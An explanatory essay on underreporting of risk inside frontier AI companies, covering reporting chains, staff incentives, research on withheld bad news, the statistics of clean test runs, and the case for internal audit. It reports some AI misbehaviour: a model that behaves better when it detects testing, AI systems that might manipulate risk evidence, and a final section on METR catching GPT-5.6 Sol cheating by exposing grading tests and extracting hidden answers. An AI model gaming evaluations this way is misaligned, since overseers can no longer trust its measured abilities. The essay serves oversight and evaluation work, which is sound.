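# Why risk goes underreported inside AI companies, and what internal audit can do about it

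## Who reports risk to whom inside an AI company?

Risk reporting inside an AI company means that the staff who build and test an AI system tell their superiors what could go wrong with it. It matters most at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Their researchers are usually the first to see what a new model can do. Directors, regulators and customers find out later, mostly from documents the company's staff write.

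A board cannot oversee a risk that nobody describes to it accurately. This problem predates AI, and many companies in other industries deal with it through internal audit, a team independent of management that checks whether risk management works and reports to the board. Schuett (2024), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, proposed that AI companies do the same. Based on public information, he found that none of the frontier developers seemed to have such a team at the time.

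### The path of a finding

A finding starts with a test, which researchers run while a model is in training and again before its release. They look for dangerous abilities, such as helping to make a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks, and for misbehaviour such as deceiving users. According to Schuett, the people who build the model often run the tests during training, while a separate team may run more before release, using prompts the builders have not seen. How much a test reveals depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do. A model that fails a task at first may manage it when testers prompt it to reason in steps, or let it try many times and keep the best answer.

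Staff then compare the results with the capability thresholds in the company's published safety framework. A threshold is the level of a dangerous ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. Once a model can do this, Anthropic recommends that its developer make a "strong argument" that the model will not make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. Anthropic expects to meet that standard itself but does not guarantee it.

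A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Part of the evidence concerns controls, which are measures meant to keep a risk within limits, such as a test, a monitor, or a required sign-off.

Comparing a result with a threshold takes judgement. Anthropic (2026) determined in February that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and that it required assessments "more subjective than we would like". When a result doesn't clearly fall on one side of a threshold, the decision depends more on how somebody words the report.

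At the end of the reporting path, someone decides whether to train the model further, let staff use it internally, or release it. The first two decisions are easy to overlook. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) points out that an advanced model may do harm before public release, through misuse by insiders, theft, or its own actions. A risk report that is ready only in time for the release comes too late to help prevent such harm.

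By then, several people have passed the finding along. The table follows an invented case in which a model, in 12 of 400 attempts, gave usable help with one step of making a pathogen. Job titles and reporting layers differ between companies.

| Person | What this person sees | What this person passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | All 400 raw transcripts | A sheet of scores, with notes on the 12 |
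| Team lead | The scores, the notes, a few transcripts | A one-page summary: usable help in 3% of attempts, all on one step |
| Safety team | Summaries of some twenty tests | A risk assessment: the model is probably below the threshold |
| Executive | A slide with one line for each risk | A recommendation to release with the present safeguards |
| Board | The recommendation and a short explanation | Approval, or questions |

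Nobody in this case has done anything wrong. Directors cannot read 400 transcripts for each of twenty tests, so somebody has to summarise them. But this means the directors, who have the most power to stop the release, see the least evidence and cannot tell from a slide whether the summaries behind it were fair. Schuett describes this as a principal-agent problem. The board (the principal) is legally responsible for overseeing risk, while the executives (the agents) do the work and have the information. Non-executive directors work part-time and depend on the executives, who may tell the board what they think it wants to hear.

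AI systems may also come to write part of the report. Anthropic expects that at a higher capability threshold they might do much of the research and analysis behind a risk assessment. It wants developers at that point to check whether the systems have manipulated the evidence. Such manipulation would distort the assessment before any human read it.

### Underreporting

Underreporting means reporting less risk than one has seen or could have seen. It takes four forms, which the pathogen test can illustrate. In the plainest form, omission, the team lead decides that the prompts behind the 12 transcripts were too unusual to matter and leaves the transcripts out of the summary without saying so. In the second, delay, the researcher holds the result back until a second run confirms it, and that run finishes a week after the release. The third is softer wording, such as changing "gives usable help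 with one step" to "shows early signs of relevant knowledge". The fourth is not looking, which leaves no bad result to report. The team knows that the model does better with many tries at each question and has time to test it that way, but gives it one try and reports the score.

Underreporting doesn't require a lie, because every sentence in a summary can be true and still leave the reader with too low an estimate of the risk. It may also be unintentional. Schuett suggests that researchers and engineers with strong incentives to deploy a model quickly might play down or ignore worrying results "consciously or not". A team lead who has read the 12 transcripts and writes that the test found nothing of concern has both lied and underreported, but a rule against false statements would catch only that kind of case. To find the others, somebody has to compare the summary with the transcripts,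 and the list of tests that staff ran with the list of tests they could have run.

The definition needs limits, or it would cover every imperfect report. A team lead who mentions the 12 transcripts and explains why they seem unimportant has reported the risk, even if the explanation turns out to be wrong. "Could have seen" should cover only what staff would have found with tests they knew about and had the means to run, since no developer can test for every relevant ability.

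Risk can also get lost even when everyone reports fully. *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026), a bulletin for boards from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), warns that company-wide risks become harder to detect when each department keeps its information to itself. Security staff may report fully on model theft, and biology testers on the pathogen result, without anyone asking what a thief could do with this particular model.

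A 2024 case illustrates the difference between weak testing and underreporting. After a year under the first version of its safety framework, Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and reported that some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as prompting the model to reason in steps. But Anthropic also said that its internal report on the model's capabilities disclosed the gap, so readers of that report could discount the scores. If the company's account is right, the testing was weak but staff reported it upward honestly. More thorough testing can also delay reporting. The same review recorded a round of tests that finished three days late, and Anthropic said the extra time had allowed better elicitation.

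### Reporting upward and telling the public

So far the finding has been reported only upward, from researcher to board. Public disclosure is a separate process, with different writers and readers and its own reasons for leaving things out. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports on its models with redactions to protect information such as details of its training methods and the names of organisations it works with. In February 2026 it released what it called the "external-facing version" of a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, which implies that there is also an internal version. Differences between the two versions are not evidence that the board saw too little.

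Evidence about what a company disclosed therefore doesn't show whether its upward reporting works. Suppose a leaked memo proves that executives knew of a dangerous ability and that the company kept quiet about it. The company failed the public, but its upward reporting worked, because the finding reached the executives. Another company may publish a long and candid report that omits the worst results because its writers relied on summaries that left them out.

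Rules for AI companies usually set separate duties for reporting risk inside the company and reporting it outside. Many frontier developers have committed to the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. As Gomez and colleagues explain, the Code requires a signatory to assign responsibility for assessing how it manages systemic risk, and to have the results reported to its board or an equivalent body. A signatory must also submit a Safety and Security Model Report before release and update it as risks change, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, drew mainly on the Code for its template, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which likewise has one part on these reports and another on who inside the company is responsible for risk. Outside review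 can reduce the gap between what a company knows and what it publishes. Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes it, an independent third party reviews a report on a "highly capable" model if the company has redacted it significantly. The reviewer can compare the published text with the full one, but whether the full one contains everything the researchers saw depends on reporting inside the company.

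### The Three Lines Model

Companies commonly use the Three Lines Model to divide the work of managing and checking risk. It separates those who run an activity, those who oversee its risks, and internal audit, which checks both. The IIA (2020) published the model as an update of the Three Lines of Defense. According to Schuett, most listed companies have adopted it, and it is especially popular in finance, though it has critics. A new official text replaced the 2020 paper on July 8, 2026, according to The IIA's *Statements of Position*. Mims (2026) reports in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, a summary for an accounting firm's clients, that the core structure stayed the same.

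At an AI company, the first line consists of the researchers who train the model and the product staff who ship it. They own the risk, so if the model helps with a pathogen, they are responsible for fixing the model or holding it back. The second line supports, monitors and challenges them. For example, a risk team might maintain the safety framework, read the summary of the pathogen test and ask for another run with stronger elicitation. The third line is internal audit. An auditor might pick a past release, check that staff ran every test the framework requires, trace the executive's slide back to the transcripts, and report the findings to the board.

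The lines are roles and need not match departments. The IIA accepts that one team, or even one person, may hold both first-line and second-line roles. An AI safety researcher may do both, since training a model to refuse dangerous requests is first-line work and judging whether the refusals are good enough is second-line work. The IIA also regards second-line staff as "never fully independent from management", even when they report directly to the board, because their advice forms part of management's decisions.

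This is why the board needs two kinds of message. Schuett describes a chief risk officer, the executive in charge of risk management, who tells the board how large the risk is, and a head of internal audit who tells the board how far to trust that report. In the pathogen case, the risk officer might report that the model is below the threshold, and the auditor might add that this claim rests on a single try at each question. When the evidence allows it, the auditor provides assurance, which is a reasoned statement, backed by evidence, that a control or a claim holds. Frontier developers already buy some assurance from outside, mostly tests of particular abilities and security certificates. In late 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that this outside assurance covered how the companies govern themselves or whether they follow their own safety frameworks.

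Several other groups do work that resembles internal audit. A safety team builds safeguards or assesses risks, so it cannot give an independent opinion on its own work. Red team staff attack a system and list the faults they find. Internal audit would check whether anyone fixed those faults, and whether the red team had enough time and access to find the serious ones. An external auditor is more independent of management than any employee can be, but usually sees less. Internal audit is meant to have unrestricted access to the company's information, and it can return to the same question every month. It answers to the board and takes no part in the decisions it examines.

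Outside corporate governance, as Schuett notes, people use "internal audit" loosely for any audit by a company's own staff, including engineers who check their own model. In the strict sense, it means a permanent unit with a defined task and a direct line to the board. An "audit office" that answers only to the head of research would not qualify. Companies may call an internal audit unit a bureau, an office or a function. "Function" is the profession's own term, and the IIA applies it to a single professional as well as to a group.

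## Why would researchers and managers report less risk than they see?

Everyone who passed the finding along in the pathogen case had personal reasons to prefer a mild report. A company that makes money by releasing models tends to reward the people who get them released, and a finding that delays a release can hurt the person who reports it. Even an honest team lead who hopes the 12 transcripts are unimportant will look harder for reasons to dismiss them than for reasons to worry.

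### The incentives

Launch dates make it harder to raise problems found late. Suppose the researcher reads the 12 transcripts nine days before release, and a second run with stronger elicitation would take two weeks. Asking for that run means asking the company to delay the release, perhaps while a competitor releases first. HealthCare.gov, the US government's health insurance website, had a fixed launch date of October 1, 2013, and worked badly for weeks afterwards. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting*, consultants had warned of many of its faults in late March, and some White House officials heard about the warning in April. Some lawmakers said that in September Congress was still hearing that the project was on track.

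There is less evidence about launch pressure at AI companies. In early 2024, TIME's *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says* described a report that the US State Department had commissioned from the company Gladstone AI. A worker at an unnamed AI company told Gladstone that their employer was lax about safety because it didn't want to slow its work down. This is one anonymous worker's view, reported third-hand. Competition can also affect people who care a great deal about safety. A researcher who thinks rivals are less careful may conclude that a delay would make the world more dangerous, and so keep an uncertain finding quiet.

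Equity, meaning shares or similar rights in a company, gives staff a direct interest in the company's growth. According to *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024), an article in the technology newsletter Platformer, OpenAI's commercial prospects stood to make its employees' equity worth millions of dollars. The article presents this as one reason most of them threatened to quit in late 2023 unless Sam Altman, whom the board had just fired as chief executive, came back.

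Promotion favours shipped work because it is easy to see. A researcher can point to a model that millions of people use, but can hardly prove that a delay prevented a disaster. MIT Sloan Management Review reports that, in a survey of about 250 people working on state government projects, those with higher career ambitions were more likely to misreport how a project was going.

Loyalty discourages people from reporting risk because a report usually reflects badly on a colleague's work. If a researcher reports that the model gives usable help with a pathogen, the colleagues who built its safeguards look careless. They may be friends who worked weekends to finish on time, and the researcher will need their help with the next model.

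Researchers may also fear being wrong. The 12 transcripts might mean very little, since real attackers may never write such prompts. If the researcher raises the alarm and nothing bad happens, colleagues will remember the delay, whereas nobody would have known about the doubt if the researcher had kept quiet. Keeping quiet will look like a mistake only if harm occurs and someone traces it back to this test, which could take years.

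Some staff don't report risks because they expect that reporting won't change anything, and sometimes they are right. In three failed Canadian software projects, participants warned people who could have stopped the work that it was in trouble, but it continued. Auditors told the researchers who studied these projects that executives often played down or ignored their warnings.

### How a manager's position differs

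For the researcher in the pathogen case, finding dangerous abilities is the job, so the 12 transcripts are partly a success and might make a good publication. But the team lead has promised an executive a release date, and a bad result may make it look as if the team did its work badly. MIT Sloan Management Review describes a study in which employees were less likely to report a potential problem when they believed they were responsible for it than when they believed someone else, such as a contractor, was. Project managers also said that an executive's power over their careers affected whether they made their reports rosier. They were less willing to be truthful about a project that a senior manager had thought up and repeatedly championed. A frontier developer's next flagship model will often be such a project.

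The researcher usually has less money at stake but also less power. NYU Stern summarises three studies (a laboratory experiment, a survey of healthcare workers and a survey across many industries) in which people who felt they had little power at work were more likely to withhold concerns. The effect was much weaker when they thought their supervisor was open to hearing them. A team lead can therefore affect what the researcher reports by showing that they are open to hearing concerns.

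Managers also receive bad news, and they may discourage it without meaning to. In *Sounds of Silence*, a short version of the theory of "organisational silence" they published in 2000, Morrison and Milliken trace widespread silence partly to senior managers' fear of negative feedback, which people find less credible and more threatening when it comes from subordinates. They also trace it to beliefs that managers rarely state, for example that staff are self-interested, that senior managers know best, and that agreement is a sign of a healthy organisation. A manager with such beliefs may see a warning about a model as resistance to a launch and respond with irritation. Staff then stop offering warnings, and the manager may take their silence for agreement. This is a theory, and Morrison and Milliken did not measure how often it happens.

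### A simple model of the choice to report

A short formula shows how these incentives combine. A person moved only by private interest reports a risk if

q × s × H + R > C

where q is the chance that the report changes the decision, s is the share of the harm that the reporter would bear, H is the size of the harm, R is any reward for reporting, and C is the personal cost.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the harm would come to $10 billion and the researcher would bear one millionth of it, or $10,000. If a report has a one in ten chance of changing the decision, it is worth $1,000 to the researcher. Speaking up would bring no reward and cost $50,000 in lost pay, so someone who cared only about money would keep quiet. But the same report is worth $1 billion to all the people the harm would fall on together, or 20,000 times what it costs the researcher.

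Better listening alone wouldn't close this gap, because even a report that was certain to change the decision would be worth only $10,000 to the researcher. Doubt about the harm widens the gap. The example assumes the harm is certain unless somebody acts. If the researcher thinks it has a 1% chance of occurring, the private value of the report falls from $1,000 to $10.

People can also soften a report rather than report fully or keep quiet. Suppose a softened report has a 2% chance of changing the decision and costs the researcher only $100 in goodwill. If the harm is again certain, the softened report is worth $200 to the researcher and leaves them $100 better off, while the full report leaves them $49,000 worse off. A researcher acting only in their own interest would therefore choose the softened report over both silence and a full report. This may be why underreporting so often takes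 the form of mild wording, which lets the writer feel that they have reported the problem.

Owning equity can make reporting worthwhile for a researcher. Suppose the researcher owns $2 million of the company's shares and the harm would make them worthless. If the harm is certain, a one in ten chance of preventing it is worth about $200,000 to the researcher, well above the $50,000 cost of reporting. If the harm has a 1% chance of occurring, the report is worth only about $2,000. With these numbers, the researcher gains from reporting only if the harm is more than about 25% likely. Equity therefore gives staff a reason to report a probable disaster that would ruin the company, but much less reason to report an improbable one, or one that would harm outsiders without ruining the company.

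The formula leaves out conscience, which can change the answer. In the original example, the researcher has no shares and the harm is certain. If they count a stranger's loss as even one ten-thousandth as important as their own, the report is worth about $100,000 to them and they make it. If the harm has only a 1% chance, they would need to count a stranger's loss as about one two-hundredth as important as their own to make the report. Most people probably care about others at least that much, though few think about an uncertain finding in this way.

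Reputation is missing too, and it can either encourage or discourage reporting, since colleagues may remember the researcher as the person who was right or as a troublemaker. Legal liability for concealing a danger would give staff a reason to report it. But if only those who knew of a danger were liable, staff would also have a reason not to look for one.

Each remedy for underreporting changes a different term, and most have a drawback.

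| Term | What could change it | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| q, the chance of changing the decision | A fixed route to people who can stop a release and must answer | They may answer and still ignore the finding |
| s, the reporter's share of the harm | Pay that the company holds back for years and cancels if a hidden danger comes to light | Nobody can bear a large share of a catastrophe |
| H, the harm as the reporter sees it | Better tests, which leave less doubt about a result | They take time, which a launch date may not allow |
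| R, the reward | Bonuses or promotion for useful findings | Staff may exaggerate |
| C, the personal cost | Anonymous reporting and protection from retaliation | Readers may trust an anonymous report less |

Internal audit can make it safer for a researcher to disclose a worrying result, because handing over transcripts at an auditor's request is following the rules rather than volunteering bad news. This works only if staff cooperate. MIT Sloan Management Review describes a study of state government managers who reported to an oversight board. Several units responded to auditors by hiding the true state of their projects. The auditors concluded that the staff were incompetent or deceptive and looked harder, which led the staff to hide more. The researchers recommended building trust between auditors and staff, for instance by holding regular meetings that also cover what went well.

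### Experiments on bad news

People are slow to pass on bad news even when they have no job or money at stake. The psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser demonstrated this in 1970 and called it the MUM effect, for keeping "Mum about Undesirable Messages". The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect* describes their experiment. Participants who thought they had come to compare deodorants overheard that a man called Glen Lester should phone home at once for news, which was very good in one group and very bad in the other. When Lester walked in, nine participants immediately gave him the full message if the news was good, but only two did if it was bad. Both groups said they felt equally responsible for telling him.

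Participants with bad news often told Lester to call home without saying whether the news was good or bad. Lester then prompted those who hadn't mentioned the call by saying he was anxious about one. According to Propaganda for Change's *Stay away from bad news!* (2014), a post on a student blog at the University of Warwick, all but one participant eventually passed the message on, though some still left out that the news was bad. A team lead might similarly write that a test "produced some results of interest" without saying that the results were bad.

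The numbers in that experiment were small, but later researchers found the same reluctance. For *On the Hesitation to Share Bad News*, Dibble (2008) had some of 165 participants tell a friend or a stranger the score on a fake test. They waited longer before giving a low score than a high one, whether or not they knew the other person. Some of them questioned whether the test was valid, but only when the score was low. The same habit could distort safety testing. If a team asks whether the prompts were fair after every worrying result and never after a reassuring one, its reports will understate the risk even if each doubt is reasonable.

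Researchers disagree about why people hold back bad news. Charles Bond and Evan Anderson asked participants to give someone a test result. Participants were slower to deliver bad results than good ones only when they believed the test-taker could see them, which suggests that people hesitate in order to look considerate. Dibble (2017), in *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, found signs of concern for the other person instead. He asked students to imagine knowing whether a close friend had passed an exam. On a scale from 1 to 7, their reluctance to tell the friend averaged 5.44 for a fail and 2.27 for a pass, and it was much more closely related to fear of distressing the friend than to fear of blame. But these students only imagined the conversation, and the friend was close. Anonymous reporting should help if staff mainly want to protect their image, but it will help less if they mainly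 want to spare a colleague.

According to The Decision Lab, people are reluctant to pass on bad news only when they believe it directly affects the person who hears it. A bad test result directly affects an executive whose launch depends on it, but not an internal auditor. Staff may therefore find it easier to tell the auditor, although none of the studies described here tested this in a company. People may also be more reluctant to pass on bad news when it is important. In *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown*, researchers left postcards on public transport in five European cities, as if they had been lost. In every city but Madrid, finders sent back more cards with good news than with bad, but only when the message was important.

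### Silence at work

Ordinary employees also describe holding back. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 part-time business students who worked full-time in fields such as finance, consulting and pharmaceuticals. Thirty-four of them (85%) said they had at least once felt unable to tell their bosses about an issue they thought was important.

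When asked why, 30% mentioned fear of being labelled a "troublemaker" or "complainer", 27.5% mentioned damage to relationships, 25% thought speaking up would be futile, 22.5% mentioned punishment such as losing a job or promotion, and 20% mentioned harm to somebody else. People could give several reasons. About a third also mentioned their own inexperience or low rank, which is probably the closest of these reasons to a fear of being wrong. More people mentioned labels and relationships than punishment, so lost pay is only part of C. But the two are connected, because someone with a bad reputation may lose the cooperation they need to do their job, and then miss a promotion.

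Silence also spreads among colleagues. Of the 34 interviewees who had held back, 26 said colleagues knew about the same problem and were also uncomfortable raising it. In the formula, q falls when each person expects somebody else to speak, or takes the others' silence as a sign that speaking is useless. Rumour can make this worse. Morrison and Milliken give the example of someone who disagrees openly and then misses a promotion for an unrelated reason. Colleagues connect the two events, and soon everyone believes the company punishes dissent. Milliken and colleagues add that frightened people tend to overestimate the danger, which a cost-benefit calculation doesn't capture.

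The 85% counts people who had ever kept quiet about something important, so it doesn't measure how many problems go unreported. The participants had volunteered for a study about speaking to superiors. The topics they avoided were mostly everyday ones, such as a colleague's poor work, flawed procedures or pay, and only 20% mentioned ethics or fairness.

### Biased reports in software projects

Software projects offer a closer comparison, because their managers have to report regularly. In a 2007 study, Snow, Keil and Wallace reviewed the records of 56 experienced software project managers. According to MIT Sloan Management Review, the managers wrote biased reports 60% of the time, and the bias was more than twice as likely to be optimistic as pessimistic. If so, more than 40% of all reports were too optimistic and fewer than 20% were too pessimistic.

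A misleading report may also contain an honest mistake. *A Framework for Assessing the Reliability of Software Project Status Reports (2015)* separates error, where the manager misjudges the project, from bias, where the manager knows its true state but slants the report. Together, they can make a project's reported state very different from its true state. Snow and his colleagues concluded that pessimists wrote the most accurate reports, because their pessimism offset their errors. A board that wants accurate reports therefore needs good tests to reduce error and candid staff to reduce bias.

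Bias also depends on the project. *Biased project status reports* (Anandasivam and Premm, 2009) describes a survey of 91 professionals who had worked on computer systems for government agencies. Those on large and important projects were more likely to slant their reports, and so were those whose projects lacked controls. Frontier models are large and important projects. The quality of controls varies between companies, and a company can change its own.

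### How far this carries over to AI companies

None of these studies looked at AI companies. The experiments on bad news show a general human tendency, but their participants were students passing messages to strangers, with no manager, shares or launch date to consider. The research on silence is closer, but *Employee Voice and Silence* (Morrison, 2022), a review of 158 papers, covers only informal, voluntary communication with superiors. That excludes test reports that a company requires. Such a requirement makes complete silence harder, but researchers can still soften the wording or skip tests.

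Project status reports are the closest comparison, but they differ from risk reports in two ways. A troubled software project eventually misses its deadline or fails to work, which exposes its manager's rosy reports. Most risks don't turn into harm, so an understated risk may never come to light, and people have less reason to fear being caught. On the other hand, a late project usually embarrasses its manager, while a dangerous ability can be a sign that the team built a very capable model, so staff may report it more freely.

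Many people also joined AI companies because they worry about what AI could do, which should make them more willing to speak up. A study described in MIT Sloan Management Review found that people with a stronger sense of personal morality were more willing to report bad news about a defective product that could hurt others. Jeremie Harris, an author of the Gladstone report, told TIME that the people who followed the risks most closely were often the most worried. Such people may well report risks that the simple formula predicts they would hide.

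But concern about safety can also keep people quiet. Harris said that many of those who confided in his team expected to lose their influence over important decisions if they went public. The same worry could discourage reporting inside a company. A researcher who wants a say in decisions about a much more dangerous future model may decide not to object to the current one, and may decide the same next time. The most worried people may also leave, as several OpenAI safety staff did in 2024, and those who stay may be less inclined to object. Safety-minded staff probably reduce underreporting, but a board can't assume that they prevent it.

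### The incentive to overstate danger

AI companies and their researchers can also gain from making risks sound larger. Customers and investors may see a warning that a model could break into computer networks as evidence that the model is powerful. A large company may welcome strict safety rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. A safety team that finds dangers has a better case for more staff and computing power, and a researcher may get more attention for an alarming result than for a reassuring one. Even in software projects, some of the biased reports were too pessimistic, perhaps because their writers wanted more time or lower expectations.

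Outsiders often can't tell a justified warning from an inflated one. In June 2024, 11 current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter saying that they couldn't voice their concerns about AI risks. Platformer noted that the signatories gave few details. The one specific complaint in a New York Times article about the letter was about a version of GPT-4 that some staff believed Microsoft had released without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. The signatories might have given so little detail because they were exaggerating or because, as they said, confidentiality agreements kept them from saying more.

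A company can overstate danger in public and understate it internally, because the two kinds of statement have different consequences. A public warning that AI might one day be catastrophic delays no product, and nobody can prove it wrong for years. But if an internal report finds that next month's model can help someone work with a pathogen, the launch may be stopped, and colleagues can check the finding within days. An executive who often speaks about the dangers of AI may sincerely believe in them and still receive a softened summary of the test results.

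Rewards for reporting risk need care for the same reason. In the invented example, a $60,000 bonus would be enough to make the researcher speak up, but it would pay the same to someone who described 12 harmless transcripts as dangerous. Repeated false alarms would then lower q for everyone, because a messenger's credibility strongly affects whether people treat bad news as relevant, according to MIT Sloan Management Review. A company could avoid this by rewarding accurate reports rather than alarming ones, and by checking summaries for exaggeration as well as omissions.

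## How does a technical success come to be described as safe?

The description of a good result also changes as people pass it up a company. Each person can make it a little shorter and stronger, until a narrow finding has become a general promise.

Suppose the developer in the pathogen case retrains its model after the 12 worrying transcripts and tests it again. The researcher sends the model 300 requests for help with making a pathogen, and it gives usable help with none of them. The researcher writes "no failures in 300 runs under these conditions" and attaches a page describing them. Staff wrote all the requests in English, and each was a single message. A filter that blocks dangerous answers was on. Another AI model judged which answers counted as usable help.

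The team lead shortens this to "no failures found", leaving out the number of attempts and the conditions. A reader then can't tell whether the team made 30 attempts or 30,000, and nobody further up the company will learn that the team never tried a long conversation or another language.

The executive then tells the board that "the model is safe", which turns the researcher's description of a test result into a prediction about what will happen in use. The prediction also covers dangers unrelated to the test, such as breaking into computer networks. And the executive doesn't say what the model is safe enough for, which a safety case has to state.

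Medical researchers know this problem well. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing evidence on the harms of treatments, discusses trials that report "the drug was safe" because no patient had a serious side effect. It tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects, how many patients they studied and for how long.

### What 300 clean runs can show

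A short calculation shows how much risk a clean result leaves open. Let p be the chance that the model fails on any one run, and assume the runs are independent, so that the result of one doesn't affect the odds of another. The chance that one run is clean is 1 − p, and the chance that all n runs are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians look for the failure rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

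(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators require it for setting an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that no patient had during a drug's trials.

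After 300 runs without a failure, the limit on the failure rate is 3/300, or 1%. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) gives the expected number of failures as the failure rate times the number of uses. At a rate of 1%, a million requests like those in the test would produce about 10,000 failures.

The 95% confidence means that if the model failed more than 1% of the time, a test of this size would come out clean less than 5% of the time. The actual failure rate could be zero, but a test this small can easily miss a rate below 1%. A model that fails once in every thousand runs has a 74% chance of passing all 300, and would fail about 1,000 times in a million uses.

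To bring the limit down to one in a million, the team would need three million clean runs. A developer with several safeguards could get there with fewer runs by multiplying their failure rates, but only if the safeguards fail independently. If tests show that the model gives dangerous answers at most 1% of the time and that the filter lets through at most 1% of them, the two together would fail at most once in 10,000 requests if their failures were independent. But a request in an obscure language, for example, might get past both. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) notes that when failures can depend on each other in any way, testing the parts has no advantage over testing the whole system.

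The number of runs can also mislead. If the 300 runs were 30 requests sent ten times each, and the model nearly always treats the same request the same way, the test provides little more evidence than 30 runs would, and the limit is closer to 10%. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compares how AI developers have reported results at or near zero. An OpenAI result came from repeated attempts at one task. Anthropic counted tasks and allowed the model 30 tries at each. Google counted a challenge as solved if at least one of 5 to 30 attempts succeeded. None of these counts can simply replace n in the formula. The comparison used one selected document per developer, so it doesn't show how common each practice is. The paper also warns that "0%" need not mean zero when a developer gives neither the number of attempts nor the rounding.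 One failure in 300 runs is 0.33%, which rounds to 0%.

### When the test doesn't resemble use

The rule of three applies only to requests like those in the test. Real attackers may disguise their purpose, split a question into harmless-looking parts or keep trying for weeks. If the staff who wrote the 300 requests didn't think of a method, the test doesn't measure how often that method works.

A model may also notice that it is being tested and behave better than it would in use. In that case, more runs of the same test don't help, because they all measure the model's behaviour under test. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) argues that combining different kinds of test may not help much either. If the model follows a single strategy whenever it suspects a test, that strategy affects all the results, which limits what testers can learn by combining them.

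The same paper proves that every test size has a rate of harm below which a clean result is not useful evidence of safety, however varied the prompts are. The proof assumes independent runs and a fixed rule for what counts as harm. A stricter rule that also counts borderline answers can help, because these are more common than fully harmful ones and so easier to measure. In the invented test, the researcher could count every answer that gave a relevant hint, and the board would learn more from ten hints in 300 runs than from zero complete recipes.

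### Choices that tilt a result

Before anyone rewords a result, the people running the test have made choices that affect it. Each choice may have a respectable reason.

Weak elicitation is the easiest flaw to overlook. A model that refused every plain request might have answered an attacker who pretended to be a vaccine researcher.

Teams also decide which runs to discard. Suppose the researcher made 302 runs and the model gave usable help in two of them, both when the filter had crashed. The team calls these two technical errors and reports 300 clean runs, with a limit of 1%. If it had kept them, the limit would be about 2%, and the board would have learned that the filter can crash. Sometimes it is right to discard a run, for instance when the request never reached the model, but readers can judge this only if the report lists the discarded runs.

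Which metric a summary leads with can matter even more. In the original pathogen test, the model gave usable help in 3% of attempts. If attempts are independent, a person who tries 30 times has a 60% chance of getting usable help at least once. A summary can lead with either figure, but the 60% is closer to what a determined attacker would experience.

A team that stops testing when it gets a clean result can get one by luck. A model that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure. Suppose the team adjusts the model after each set with a failure and runs a fresh set of 300, up to five sets in total. If the adjustments do nothing, the chance of getting a clean set rises to about 22%. A report that mentions only the last set makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

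Finally, a team can move the threshold for failure once it knows the result. After reading three borderline answers, it might decide that "usable help" should mean complete instructions, which turns three failures into none. The new definition may be better, but the team probably wouldn't have looked for it if the result had been good. A team can guard against this by writing the definition down before the test, or by reporting the result under several definitions, as *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* does. The paper first counts only harmful answers, then adds other answers where the model should have refused, and then adds gibberish.

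### The time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol

A test of an OpenAI model in June 2026 shows how much one scoring rule can change a result. METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's "50% time horizon", which is how long a task takes a human when the model can complete it half the time. The model often cheated on the software tasks. In one case, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests METR would use to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up.

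| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours (95% interval) |
| By discarding the attempts | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours (95% interval) |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

Each rule has a flaw. Counting cheating as success overstates a model's ability, because a model that copies the answer hasn't shown that it can do the work. Counting cheating as failure may understate its ability, since the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly, and finding a loophole in a test is a skill that matters for safety. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks.

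A summary could truthfully report a time horizon of 11.3 hours under METR's standard method. That is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. A board that saw only this number would think the test had shown that the model was unremarkable. An honest summary might read: "The test could not measure this model's time horizon because the model cheated too often. Depending on how we score the cheating, the estimate runs from 11 hours to more than 270. Other evidence suggests that the model is not far ahead of existing ones."

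METR's report is close to this. METR gave all three numbers, called none of them robust, and relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. OpenAI supplied those benchmark scores, and its communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post. METR said the review did not change its conclusions, but acknowledged that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on confidential information.

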